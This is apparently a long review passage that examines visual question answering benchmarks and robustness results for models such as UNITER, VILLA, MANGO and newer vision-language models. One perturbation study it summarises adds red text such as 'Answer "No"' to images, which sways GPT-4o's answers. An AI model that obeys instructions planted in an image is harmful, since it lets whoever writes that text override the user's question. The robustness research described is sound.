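In *VQA-LOL*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) built VQA-LOL Compose from yes/no questions in VQA v2 on which all the annotators had agreed. They combined pairs of questions about the same photograph. For a photograph of a man at an open fridge, the answer to "Is there beer?" is yes and the answer to "Is the man wearing shoes?" is no, so the answer to "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?" is yes. Each pair gives ten new questions: two negate a single question, four use "and", and four use "or".

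For VQA-LOL Supplement, a program generated the added clause from object labels and captions. If a photograph shows a man with a hat, a cup and a cell phone, the answer to "Is he wearing a hat and is there a cell phone?" is yes, but the answer to "Is he wearing a hat and is there a bowl?" is no. The program chose "bowl" because it is close in meaning to an object in the photograph, so questions with similar wording can have opposite answers.

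All the models in the table were fine-tuned on ordinary VQA questions only.

| Model | Compose | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| LOL, without combined questions | 48.99% | 50.54% |
| UNITER-base | 54.54% | 50.00% |
| VILLA-base | 54.90% | 56.17% |
| MANGO-base | 56.22% | 56.49% |
| UNITER-large | 58.60% | 55.95% |
| VILLA-large | 58.66% | 58.29% |
| MANGO-large | 59.45% | 60.50% |
| MANGO-large, from VILLA's weights | 61.49% | 58.83% |

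UNITER-base does no better on Supplement than guessing, which would score about 50%. MANGO adds 6.5 points on Supplement but only 1.7 on Compose, where using UNITER-large instead of UNITER-base adds 4.1.

Li and colleagues list LOL as the task-specific model to beat, which is misleading because Gokhale and colleagues built LOL on LXMERT, so it has general image-text pre-training. The scores in the table also come from a partial version trained without combined questions. The full model, trained as intended, scored 82.39% on Compose and 87.80% on Supplement. MCAN, which has no image-text pre-training, scored 52.42% on Compose, only about two points below UNITER-base.

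### Better logic or familiar inputs?

A rule that ignores the photograph would score higher than every model in the table. The rule answers "no" if the question contains "and", and "yes" if it contains "or". Two yes/no questions, each either negated or not, can be joined in four ways with each word. Exactly one of the "and" combinations is true and exactly one of the "or" combinations is false, so the rule is right three times out of four. If it guesses at random on the two questions that have neither word, it scores 70% on Compose. On Supplement, it scores about 75% if the 20 forms are equally common.

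The models struggle mainly with the questions, not the photographs. Gokhale and colleagues split each Compose question into its parts, had LXMERT answer them separately, and combined the answers with the correct formula. Accuracy rose from 50.79% to 86.38%. But splitting makes a question both shorter and logically simpler, and this result doesn't show which change matters.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating them. They trained LXMERT on questions with at most one "and", "or" or "not". It scored 83.95% on new Compose questions of this kind but only 61.99% on questions that mix the words, such as the one about beer and shoes. LOL fell from 84.60% to 66.03%. The mixed questions are only a word or two longer than the "and" questions in the training set, so length can't explain much of the drop. Both models were trained on each word separately but couldn't reliably handle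 the words in combination.

MANGO's gains are harder to interpret. The masking experiments suggest that familiarity with long inputs isn't their main cause, but the results give no evidence of better logic either. Li and colleagues report one average for each set, and a gain of a few points could come from a slight tendency to answer "no" to "and" questions. It could also come from fewer answers other than yes or no, which UNITER's answer list allows. Accuracy for each logical form would help distinguish these explanations.

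Training on combined questions helps far more than adding noise. When Gokhale and colleagues replaced half of LXMERT's yes/no training questions with Compose questions, the model scored 85.03% on Compose and 80.85% on Supplement. Its accuracy on ordinary VQA fell by about one point.

But high scores after such practice don't prove logical skill. In Supplement, a clause like "and is there no cell phone" always refers to an object that is in the photograph, so the answer is always no. The wording alone determines the answer in six of the 20 question forms, and the trained LXMERT scored at least 99.8% on all six. It scored about 95% on the four forms that only required checking whether one object was present. On the ten forms whose answer depends on the original VQA question, it scored between 76% and 82%.

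LOL also has a loss that makes its answers fit together. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" for two questions, the probability of "yes" for both has to satisfy

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p(both) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

With p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.8, the limits are 0.7 and 0.8. The loss rounds their midpoint, 0.75, to 1 and penalises the squared difference between 1 and the model's probability for the combined question. If that probability is 0.4, the penalty is 0.36. Adding this loss raised LXMERT's Compose score from 70.28% to 75.31% when it trained on both kinds of combined questions. LOL's score rose only from 81.07% to 82.39%. Because the loss compares the combined answer with the model's own answers to the parts, it can also train the model to agree with a wrong answer to one of them.

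### The steps behind an answer

A model may answer a hard question correctly for the wrong reason. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "yes" to "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" but also answers that the yellow bananas are mostly green.

The VQA-Introspect benchmark pairs reasoning questions with simpler sub-questions about what is visible. Trained crowdworkers wrote about three sub-questions for each main question. To check them, other workers answered the main questions without seeing the photograph. They got 89.3% right when they had the sub-questions and their answers, and 52% right with neither. The sub-questions and their answers therefore usually contain enough information to answer the main question, but there may be other ways to reach the same answer. For example, black spots could also show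 that a banana is ripe.

Each case in the table is a main question paired with one of its sub-questions. The last column gives the share of correct main answers that come with a wrong sub-answer. Pythia, the 2018 challenge model, is the task-specific baseline.

| Model | Both right | Only main right | Only sub-question right | Both wrong | Right main answers with a wrong sub-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
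| Pythia | 50.05% | 19.73% | 17.40% | 12.83% | 28.3% |
| UNITER-base | 56.80% | 16.53% | 16.93% | 9.74% | 22.5% |
| VILLA-base | 58.29% | 15.34% | 17.08% | 9.30% | 20.8% |
| MANGO-base | 58.33% | 15.88% | 16.76% | 9.04% | 21.4% |
| UNITER-large | 57.64% | 15.35% | 17.54% | 9.47% | 21.0% |
| MANGO-large | 62.14% | 14.71% | 15.40% | 7.74% | 19.1% |

When UNITER-base answers the main question correctly, it still makes a mistake about what is in the photograph more than a fifth of the time. MANGO lowers this share by about one percentage point for the base model and two for the large one. The large MANGO model that started from VILLA's weights gets both answers right most often, at 62.60%.

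MANGO answers more main questions and sub-questions correctly, but getting one right is still only weakly linked to getting the other right. These gains therefore don't show that MANGO ties its conclusions more closely to the evidence. UNITER-base gets 73.3% of the main questions and 73.7% of the sub-questions right. If the two were unrelated, it would get both right in 54.1% of cases. It actually does so in 56.8%, only 2.7 points more. For MANGO-base, the expected figure is 55.7% and the actual one is 58.3%, a difference of 2.6 points.

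The results for the large models suggest a simpler cause, that the noise acts as a regulariser. UNITER-large gets slightly fewer main questions right than the smaller UNITER-base (72.99% against 73.33%). For this benchmark, Li and colleagues fine-tuned on VQA v1, which has 248,000 training questions compared with 444,000 in VQA v2, so the large model may have overfitted. A regulariser would be expected to reduce overfitting, and UNITER-large's accuracy does rise, to 76.91% with MANGO and 76.18% with VILLA.

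Training directly on sub-questions has a similar limit. Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on them and added a loss that made it attend to the same parts of the image for a main question and its sub-question. The share of correct main answers with a correct sub-answer rose from 71.73% to 76.84%. On a version of the sub-questions balanced to prevent guessing from common answers, it rose only from 75.67% to 75.76%, so most of the improvement probably came from learning which answers are common.

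### Questions generated from scene graphs

*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) generates questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph, their properties and the relations between them. For example, "What color is the apple on the white table?" corresponds to a short program: select the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it, and return the apple's colour. For questions whose answer is no, the generator picks plausible false details, such as asking whether a girl is eating ice cream when she is eating cake.

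The generator produced 22 million questions, and Hudson and Manning kept 1.7 million of them in a version with more evenly distributed answers. People answer 89.3% of questions correctly, while a model given only the question answers about 42% correctly.

UNITER-base scores 59.99% and MANGO-base 60.65%. The best of the UNITER, VILLA and MANGO models reaches 61.41%. All of them trail the Neural State Machine, a task-specific model that scores 63.17%. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *Learning by Abstraction*, designed it to follow explicit steps. It first predicts a scene graph from the photograph and turns the question into a series of instructions. It then spreads its attention evenly over the objects and moves it at each step:

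pᵢ₊₁ = r · p_relation + (1 − r) · p_object

Here pᵢ₊₁ is the new distribution of attention over the objects. If the instruction concerns a relation, such as "on", r is high and attention moves along the edges of the graph. If r is low, attention goes to objects with the right properties, such as "white".

The Neural State Machine also did better on unfamiliar sentence patterns. After training on questions like "What is the table covered by?", models had to answer ones like "What is covering the table?" It scored 55.72%, compared with 47.27% for MAC, an earlier model that also works in steps but without a graph.

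Its 1.8-point lead over the best MANGO model is not a like-for-like comparison. Li and colleagues point out that it benefits from scene-graph annotations, which their method doesn't use. The published scores may also come from different test sets, since LXMERT scores 60.34% in Hudson and Manning's table but 59.78% in the MANGO paper.

GQA's training and test questions are almost equally long, averaging 8.8 and 8.5 words, so the dataset can also be used to test how much MANGO helps when the questions are familiar. MANGO raises the base model's score on GQA by 0.7 points and the large model's by 0.8. It therefore adds little to multi-step reasoning when the test questions resemble the training questions.

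### Testing and training on equivalent questions

*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* applies a related test to newer models. Its benchmark, ConVBench, has 686 images, each with two questions. Given the image, the answer to either question implies the answer to the other. For example, a model contradicts itself if it says that a batter has already hit the ball but that the ball is flying towards him.

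A pair counts as consistent if both answers are right or both are wrong. A model that guessed between two options each time would be consistent on 50% of pairs and get both answers right on 25%.

| Model | Consistent | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.8% | 71.0% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.0% | 70.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.2% | 59.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
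| ConVLM-7B | 73.4% | 66.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 62.1% | 4.4% | 57.7% |

GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on 23% of the pairs. The closed models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how newer ones would do. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny got almost every pair wrong but still counts as more consistent than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which shows the weakness of the consistency score. It did so much worse than guessing that the scoring may have rejected many of its answers for their format.

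ConVLM is Qwen2.5-VL after reinforcement learning on 5,000 photographs. GPT-4.1 wrote a pair of equivalent questions and provisional answers for each one. The reward for an answer is

r = r_accuracy + 0.5 · r_consistency

An answer gets a reward of 1.5 if both answers in the pair are right, 1 if it is right and the other is wrong, 0.5 if both are wrong, and 0 if it is wrong and the other is right. The reward favours a consistent mistake over a contradictory one, but a right answer always gets more than a wrong one.

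For the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of pairs with two right answers rose from 33.2% to 64.4%. Training with only the consistency reward reached 61.7%. That reward still uses GPT-4.1's provisional answers, because it checks whether the two answers are both right or both wrong. The run labelled as lacking the consistency reward still included it, at a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.5, and reached 60.3%. No run set the weight to zero, so the experiments can't show how much the consistency reward adds to an ordinary accuracy reward.

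Familiarity probably explains part of the gain here too, because the training pairs closely resemble the benchmark's. The model reached only 41.7% when trained on 5,000 examples from another dataset. Ordinary supervised training on the generated pairs raised the ConVBench score more than reinforcement learning did, to 67.0%, but lowered accuracy on V*Bench, a separate visual test with 191 questions, from 64.4% to 57.7%. Reinforcement learning raised V*Bench accuracy to 80.2%, which is better evidence than the ConVBench score that the model learned something general.

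### Negation in newer models

Negation is still difficult for models that match images with captions. *SpaceVLM* (2025) describes the NegBench test, in which a model has to choose the correct caption for an image from four similar ones, so guessing would score 25%. Some captions mention what is present, some mention what is absent, and some do both, like "a sofa but no dog".

*HANCLIP* (2026) reports that its training method raised the average scores of three CLIP variants: NegCLIP from 26.5% to 36.0%, SmartCLIP from 28.4% to 38.6%, and LongCLIP from 35.3% to 40.8%. The gains were larger for captions that mention both a present and an absent object than for purely negative ones.

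Object detectors that take written descriptions make a similar mistake, which *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) calls affirmative bias. They find the object named in the description and ignore the negation. Training on new captions containing negation helped, but when a complex description matched nothing in the image, the improved model still tended to mark the main object.

*SpaceVLM*'s approach is similar to splitting the questions in VQA-LOL. A small language model separates a caption into what should be present and what should be absent, so the matching model no longer has to interpret "not" by itself. *Negation Through Affirmation* continued research on the problem in November 2026. The NegBench scores apply only to matching models, which compress a whole caption into one vector. A chat model processes the question with a full language model, so it could handle "not" much better or fail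 in different ways.

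## Do answers survive changes to the image?

In *Towards Causal VQA*, Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) kept the VQA v2 questions the same but edited the photographs. They used an image-generating network to erase objects and fill the gaps with background.

### Two ways to edit a photograph

The photographs come from COCO, a collection in which annotators outlined every object of 80 kinds, so a program can list what each photograph contains. For the IV-VQA benchmark ("invariant VQA"), the program picks a kind of object that neither the question nor the answer mentions and erases every object of that kind, so the correct answer stays the same. It skips large objects, because the network fills large gaps badly, and objects that overlap much with something in the question. For CV-VQA ("covariant VQA"), which contains only counting questions, the program erases one of the counted objects, so the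 correct number falls by one.

On IV-VQA, a flip is any change in the model's answer. On CV-VQA, it is any second answer that isn't exactly one less than the first. A model that counts five dogs and then four hasn't flipped, even if the photographs show three dogs and then two. Flips can go from right to wrong, wrong to right, or wrong to wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues erased objects from images and checked whether three models changed their answers. When they erased the glass vases from some shelves, all three models changed their answer about what the shelves were made of. Erasing a pink umbrella corrected the models' answers about the colour of a balloon. Agarwal and colleagues treat such corrections as strong evidence that a model relied on the erased object. They calculate that a random disturbance would almost never produce the one right answer among 3,000, yet their simplest model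 went from wrong to right in 6.9% of cases. This calculation overstates the evidence, because a model's second choice is far more likely to be right than a random answer, and a slight disturbance can swap its top two choices.

Bad edits could also cause flips. Three people checked 4,960 edited images, all from cases where at least one model had flipped, and all three accepted the expected answer for 91.3% of the images. Faulty edits and unclear questions therefore explain some flips but not most. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a control in which the editing software redraws each image without removing anything. Redrawing affected Qwen3.5-9B much less than removing an object did. Removal changed 9.4% of the model's answers when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Some of these changes may not be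 errors, because the removed object may have mattered to the answer.

### Fewer flips, more repeated mistakes

Li and colleagues tested UNITER, VILLA and MANGO on about 120,000 edited images from IV-VQA. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 8.47 | 3.89 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 83.35 |
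| VILLA-base | 7.07 | 3.48 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 82.87 |
| MANGO-base | 7.32 | 3.55 | 2.27 | 1.49 | 82.69 |
| UNITER-large | 8.20 | 3.96 | 2.37 | 1.88 | 85.86 |
| VILLA-large | 6.70 | 3.45 | 1.95 | 1.29 | 84.79 |
| MANGO-large | 6.69 | 3.34 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 84.05 |

Both kinds of noise reduce every type of flip, but they also lower accuracy. MANGO-large is 1.8 points less accurate than UNITER-large. A model can flip less often and still be less accurate because it can give the same wrong answer before and after the image changes.

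The published figures imply that MANGO flips less often than UNITER on this benchmark because, on balance, it repeats wrong answers more often. For each pair of images, the model either flips, gives the right answer twice, or gives the same wrong answer twice. From UNITER-base to MANGO-base, flips fall by about 1.2 points and right answers to both images fall by 0.3, so repeated wrong answers must rise by about 1.5. For the large models, repeated wrong answers rise by almost 3 points. MANGO's KL penalty could have this effect, since it discourages any change of answer, right or wrong. On reworded questions, by contrast, the extra consistency came mostly from right answers.

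MANGO-base is still more accurate than UNITER-base on the full VQA v2 validation set (71.17% against 70.34%), so it must do better on the questions that IV-VQA leaves out. Those are questions where annotators disagreed or where the program found nothing safe to erase.

UNITER-base flips its answers more often than SAAA, a task-specific model that uses attention to select parts of the image, and MANGO-base flips less often. This holds for both of the flip rates that Li and colleagues give for SAAA, 7.53% in their main results and 7.85% in their appendix. Both rates come from Agarwal and colleagues, who measured 7.85% on the full test set and 7.53% on a stricter subset, where the erased object doesn't overlap at all with anything in the question. The 7.85% figure is the better comparison, because Li and colleagues used the same number of images as the full test set.

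SAAA scores 61.14% on the whole validation set, about nine points below UNITER-base's 70.34%. The appendix lists 70.26% for SAAA, but that figure covers only questions with unanimous answers. Despite its higher accuracy, UNITER-base is no steadier than SAAA when the image changes.

Li and colleagues also claim a new record on IV-VQA, with a flip rate of 6.69% for MANGO-large, but Agarwal and colleagues had already reported a lower rate of 6.52% for SNMN, a model that splits each question into sub-tasks. SNMN's low rate depended on how it was trained, however. Training it with a lower learning rate raised its accuracy from 66.0% to 67.7%, but also raised its flips on the stricter subset from 6.38% to 8.09%.

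### Counting after one object disappears

Flips are far more common on CV-VQA, where the answer has to change by exactly one.

| Model | Flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | 78.44% | 31.66% | 25.38% | 21.40% |
| UNITER-base | 40.67% | 23.21% | 10.72% | 6.74% |
| VILLA-base | 38.28% | 22.17% | 10.60% | 5.51% |
| MANGO-base | 38.11% | 22.22% | 9.97% | 5.92% |
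| UNITER-large | 36.66% | 22.05% | 9.80% | 4.81% |
| VILLA-large | 37.55% | 24.05% | 8.94% | 4.56% |
| MANGO-large | 35.52% | 21.59% | 8.55% | 5.39% |

UNITER-base's answers flip about half as often as SAAA's. Li and colleagues attribute this to pre-training, which exposed UNITER to varied images and taught it to fill in masked regions. UNITER's object detector is at least as plausible an explanation. The detector tends to give each dog its own box, whereas SAAA receives a fixed 14-by-14 grid, where one dog may cover several cells or share a cell with another. No experiment has tested the two explanations separately.

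The noise contributes much less. MANGO lowers the rate by 2.6 points for the base model and 1.1 for the large one, and VILLA raises it by 0.9 for the large one. The benchmark has only about 4,100 edited images, so differences of one point could be due to chance. Even UNITER-base gets the edited photograph wrong about a third of the time when it counts the objects in the original correctly.

Training on edited images reduces flips more on CV-VQA's counting questions than on IV-VQA. When Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned SAAA on a mixture of original and edited images, its CV-VQA flips fell from 77.7% to 52.7%, while its accuracy on the original counting questions fell only from 50.9% to 50.5%. On the stricter subset of IV-VQA, the same approach reduced flips only from 7.53% to 7.09% and lowered accuracy by a point.

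Some newer models update their counts much more reliably. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 687 pairs of images, mostly computer-generated diagrams, in which a small edit changes the correct answer. On the pairs where the edit changes a count, GPT-5.5 answered both images correctly 85.6% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 43.2% and GPT-4o 13.0%. Among the count pairs where a model got at least one image right, GPT-5.5 repeated its old answer after the edit in 3.7% of pairs and GPT-4o in 57.1%.

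However, a model can change its answer and still be wrong. Across all types of edit, Kimi K2.6 repeated its answer in just 2.9% of such pairs but got both images right in only 41.6% of all pairs. Showing the two images one after the other in the same conversation made several models less accurate. Qwen3.6-Plus fell from 80.2% of pairs correct to 49.3%, apparently because its first answer influenced its second.

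### Changes that erase nothing

A more basic test is to change the picture slightly without removing anything from it. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya ran such a test in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025). In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "yes" when asked whether an image shows two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the image is shifted two pixels to the left, with the columns pushed off the left edge reappearing on the right.

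They made 27 altered versions of each image:

- eight sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels
- eight versions with up to 16 pixels added or cropped on every side
- one version at 90% size, and two more with a black or white border that restores the original size
- two rotations, by 30 degrees in either direction
- six versions with red text near the centre, such as 'Answer "No"'

A language model, Qwen3-8B, also wrote ten rewordings of every question and translated it into 11 languages, with a request to answer in English.

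Rosenfeld and colleagues define stability by the entropy of a model's answers to all versions of a question, including the original:

H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of versions that receive answer *a*. A question counts as stable only if H is zero, which means that every version gets the same answer. If a model answers "yes" to the original and 26 altered images but "no" to one other altered image, H is 0.15 and the question is unstable. Each added version makes this strict standard harder to meet.

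The main tests used NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two photographs that have different answers. The table gives the share of images for which at least one alteration changed the answer. The open models ran without random sampling on all 7,600 benchmark items, and the two closed models ran on the first 560 images.

| Model | Shifts | Padding or cropping | Added text | Any of the 27 |
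|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 17% | 25% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 21% | 28% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 11% | 9% | 23% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14% | 13% | 13% | 36% |
| InternVL | 14% | 14% | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 19% | 18% | 92% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 17% | 41% | 49% |

For most of the open models, about a third of images are affected. Small shifts alone affect 17% of images for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 19% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's 93% is mostly due to the added text, which isn't a mild change because it tells the model what to answer. A 30-degree rotation can also change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

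The instability is concentrated in a minority of images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single alteration changes the answer about 7% of the time. All 27 alterations together affect 36% of images, whereas they would affect 86% if the changes fell at random. For an affected image, the model's answer therefore changes under about five of the 27 versions on average. Answers to counting questions are again among the least stable. On SEED-Bench, a test with several kinds of question, shifting the image changed answers for 31% of images with counting questions but only 14% of those with questions about the overall scene.

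### Stability as a sign of correctness

Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept the same answer on 67% of NaturalBench questions after rewording and 61% after translation. When the image changed, it kept the same answer on 71% according to one of the paper's tables, although another implies 64%. Only 43% of questions kept the same answer through all three kinds of change.

Stable answers are more often right. The model's overall accuracy was 78.7%, but it was 85% on questions whose answers were stable under rewording, 88% on those stable under image changes, and 91% on those stable under every change tested. These figures imply an accuracy of about 56% on questions whose answers were unstable under image changes, which is not far above guessing on a benchmark where most questions offer two answers.

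Confidence explains most of the link between stability under image changes and stability under text changes. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it when either the wording or the image changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how much information the entropy under image changes gives about the entropy under text changes. Once they accounted for the model's confidence, 28% of that information remained.

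They also used the stability of small open models to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were right. With the cut-off set so that 92% of the selected answers were correct, this method selected 40% of all correct answers, compared with 21% when using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right 82% of the time without any selection, so 92% is a moderate improvement.

Despite this link, making a model's answers more stable won't necessarily make them more accurate. Easy questions tend to get answers that are both stable and right, but MANGO's results on IV-VQA suggest that training can make wrong answers stable too.

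### Newer models

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied similar alterations to images given to the Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision families. On SEED-Bench, at least one alteration changed the answer for 37.6% of images with the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, 47.6% with the 4-billion version and 39.7% with the 8-billion version. For Gemma-3, the rate rose from 47.1% at 4 billion parameters to 67.1% at 12 billion. The larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable. LLaVA-OneVision's smallest model had the lowest rate, 19.9%, but it was right only 33% of the time, so it may have favoured the same option whatever the image showed.

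When Wani and colleagues shifted images for Qwen3-VL-2B, 6.2% of its 27,944 answers changed. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 points because here too gains and losses nearly cancelled out, with 694 answers going from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right.

The clearest measurements for the frontier models of 2026 come from Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*. They brightened or darkened images from a science benchmark by about half a photographic stop, multiplying or dividing the light by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. Each question had 15 such versions, and at least one changed the answer on 9.6% of questions for GPT-5.5, 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% for Gemma-3-12B. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar accuracy on the original images (93.2% and 91.8%).

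As with rewording, some of these changes may be random variation, which adds up over 15 attempts per question. If Claude Opus 4.8 had a 1.6% chance of changing its answer on each attempt, that alone would produce a rate of about 21.7%. For GPT-5.5, a 0.7% chance would be enough to produce its rate.

*Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) repeated its test on clean images to show how much scores vary when the images don't change. Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribed 167 of 170 diagrams exactly right in one clean run and all 170 in another. Under blur, warping and halved resolution, it got between 163 and 170 right, which is hard to tell apart from that variation. The only clear drop was to 153, under JPEG compression at quality 30. Much heavier compression, at quality 10, gave 160, so accuracy didn't fall steadily as compression increased. These results may not carry over to reasoning about a diagram, where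 a small early difference can lead to a different conclusion.

Jung and colleagues found that, in the open models, alterations that changed the answer moved the internal vectors about as far as those that didn't (15.2 versus 15.6 on average), but in different directions. Adversarial noise also differs in direction from random noise of equal length. Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, found larger internal changes when the answer changed, so distance may matter too.

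Jung and colleagues used this finding to build a method that weakens the harmful directions while the model generates its answer, but only at words where its uncertainty is high. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the method restored the original answer in 64.5% of the cases where a change in exposure had altered it. The method also changed 12.6% of the answers to unaltered images.

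## What happens when the usual answers change between training and test?

If almost every banana in a training set is yellow, a model can answer "What color is the banana?" without using the photograph, by connecting the words of the question with their most common answer. Researchers call this shortcut "language bias". It barely lowers accuracy on an ordinary test, where most bananas are also yellow, but it fails when the banana is green.

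In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) describe models that mostly answered "2" to questions beginning "how many", "white" to "what color" and "yes" to "is the". They built the VQA-CP v2 dataset (CP stands for "changing priors") to expose this pattern.

### How VQA-CP v2 separates the answers

Agrawal and colleagues merged the training and validation questions of VQA v2 and grouped them by question type and correct answer. The type is one of 65 openings, such as "What color is the". Questions with this opening form one group if the answer is "white" and another if it is "black". They put each group entirely into either training or test. The photographs come from the same collection as before, and 99% of the content words in the test questions also occur in training. The new split has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

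A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question's type scores 32.06% on VQA v2 but 8.76% on VQA-CP v2. It would score zero on VQA-CP v2 if annotators always agreed on the answer. MCB, the model that won the 2016 VQA challenge, falls from 59.71% on VQA v2 to 36.33% on VQA-CP v2.

This is harsher than a change in proportions. Apart from cases where annotators disagreed, the pairings of opening and answer in the test never appear in training.

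### The effect of embedding noise

Li and colleagues report the following accuracies on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | Accuracy | Change from UNITER of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 46.93% | – |
| VILLA-base | 46.39% | −0.54 |
| MANGO-base | 47.52% | +0.59 |
| MANGO-base, from VILLA's weights | 48.63% | +1.70 |
| UNITER-large | 50.98% | – |
| VILLA-large | 49.10% | −1.88 |
| MANGO-large | 52.76% | +1.78 |
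| MANGO-large, from VILLA's weights | 52.55% | +1.57 |

VILLA's per-example noise lowers accuracy for both the base and large models. MANGO raises accuracy for both, but the base model's gain shrinks to 0.23 points when compared with UNITER-base's other published score of 47.29%. The large model's gain is more convincing.

Training with noise is unlikely to help much when the usual answers change. Suppose the training data includes a photograph of a yellow banana. Both methods shift its region features and keep "yellow" as the correct answer. A model that always answers "yellow" to questions about bananas is already correct under every such shift, so the noise does not discourage this shortcut. If anything, training rewards the model for ignoring changes in the banana's features. The KL penalty might make this worse, because it ties the model's answers under noise to its answers on clean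 inputs, which already contain the bias.

### How MUTANT reaches 69.52%

The best result in Li and colleagues' comparison is 69.52%, from *MUTANT* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020). Their method changes the image or question so that the answer also changes. If a photograph shows two people and the program erases one, the answer to "How many people are there?" becomes "one". If it erases every object that a question asks about, "yes" becomes "no". It also inverts the colours of objects, so training can include bananas in unnatural colours. It edits questions by inserting "not", substituting the name of another object, or hiding a word. When hiding a word makes the exact answer impossible to know, the target becomes a category, such as "color".

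These rules produced about 680,000 extra training pairs. Gokhale and colleagues also added three components to the model:

- a loss that moves the model's representation of the question and image closer to a word vector for the correct answer
- a network that predicts the question's type and restricts the answers to those that suit it
- a loss that makes the model's two answers to an original and its altered version differ about as much as the two correct answers do

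MUTANT is built on LXMERT, which scores 46.23% without these changes. LXMERT's pre-training had used some of the questions, but the baseline has the same advantage, so this can't explain MUTANT's gain. An older attention model without image-text pre-training also improved, from 39.74% to 61.72%.

The gain is very uneven across kinds of answer, however.

| Kind of answer | LXMERT | MUTANT | Share of test | Contribution to the gain |
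|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 42.84% | 93.15% | 29% | 14.7 points |
| Number | 18.91% | 67.17% | 15% | 7.4 points |
| Other | 55.51% | 57.78% | 56% | 1.3 points |

About 95% of MUTANT's improvement comes from yes/no and number questions, which are also the easiest to answer by guessing. This figure follows from the published accuracies, because the overall score is a weighted average of the accuracies on the three question types.

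### Scoring well by guessing the opposite

*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) criticises three common practices in research on VQA-CP. Many methods exploit knowledge of how the data were split. Many researchers choose settings by their test scores, because the benchmark has no validation set. They also usually measure performance on ordinary questions only after retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced.

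The first practice works because answer frequencies in the training and test sets of VQA-CP v2 are roughly inverse to each other. Teney and colleagues built a guesser that picks each answer with a probability inversely proportional to its training frequency. If a question type has 80% "yes" and 20% "no" in training, the guesser picks "yes" 20% of the time and "no" 80% of the time. It uses only the opening words of the question, not the image. It still scored 83.25% on yes/no questions and 49.30% on number questions, higher than any published method in their comparison, but only 0.02% on other questions.

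If LXMERT, an ordinary model, answered the "other" questions and this guesser answered the rest, their overall score would be about 62.7%, ten points above MANGO-large's.

Another experiment shows that such gains can come with lower accuracy when the usual answers stay the same. Teney and colleagues trained a standard attention model with extra examples that paired each question with a random image, and penalised it for giving the answer that was correct for the original image. With a strong penalty, the model's VQA-CP test score rose from 38.82% to 55.37%, which is also higher than MANGO-large's. But its score fell from 64.73% to 54.24% on 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the usual answers hadn't changed. When they retrained the model on VQA v2, the drop looked much smaller, from 59.93% to 57.24%.

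Teney and colleagues therefore recommend testing one trained model on both kinds of data and judging methods by the "other" questions.

### What this means for MUTANT and MANGO

Gokhale and colleagues state that their method uses no knowledge of the test distribution, and their editing rules don't refer to it. But erasing an object to turn "yes" into "no" creates the pairings of question opening and answer that VQA-CP leaves out of its training set. The component that predicts question types also relies on the variable used to split the data.

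MUTANT's yes/no accuracy on VQA-CP v2 is suspiciously high, at 93.15%, compared with 89.01% when it is trained and tested on VQA v2. On number questions, it scores 67.17% on VQA-CP v2 and 54.21% on VQA v2. The two tests contain different questions, but a method that only resisted the shift in answers would have no obvious reason to score higher when the shift is present.

MUTANT still does much more than guess. Without retraining, the version trained on VQA-CP data scored 67.63% overall and 88.56% on yes/no questions on a standard VQA v2 test set, which blind guessing couldn't do on balanced data.

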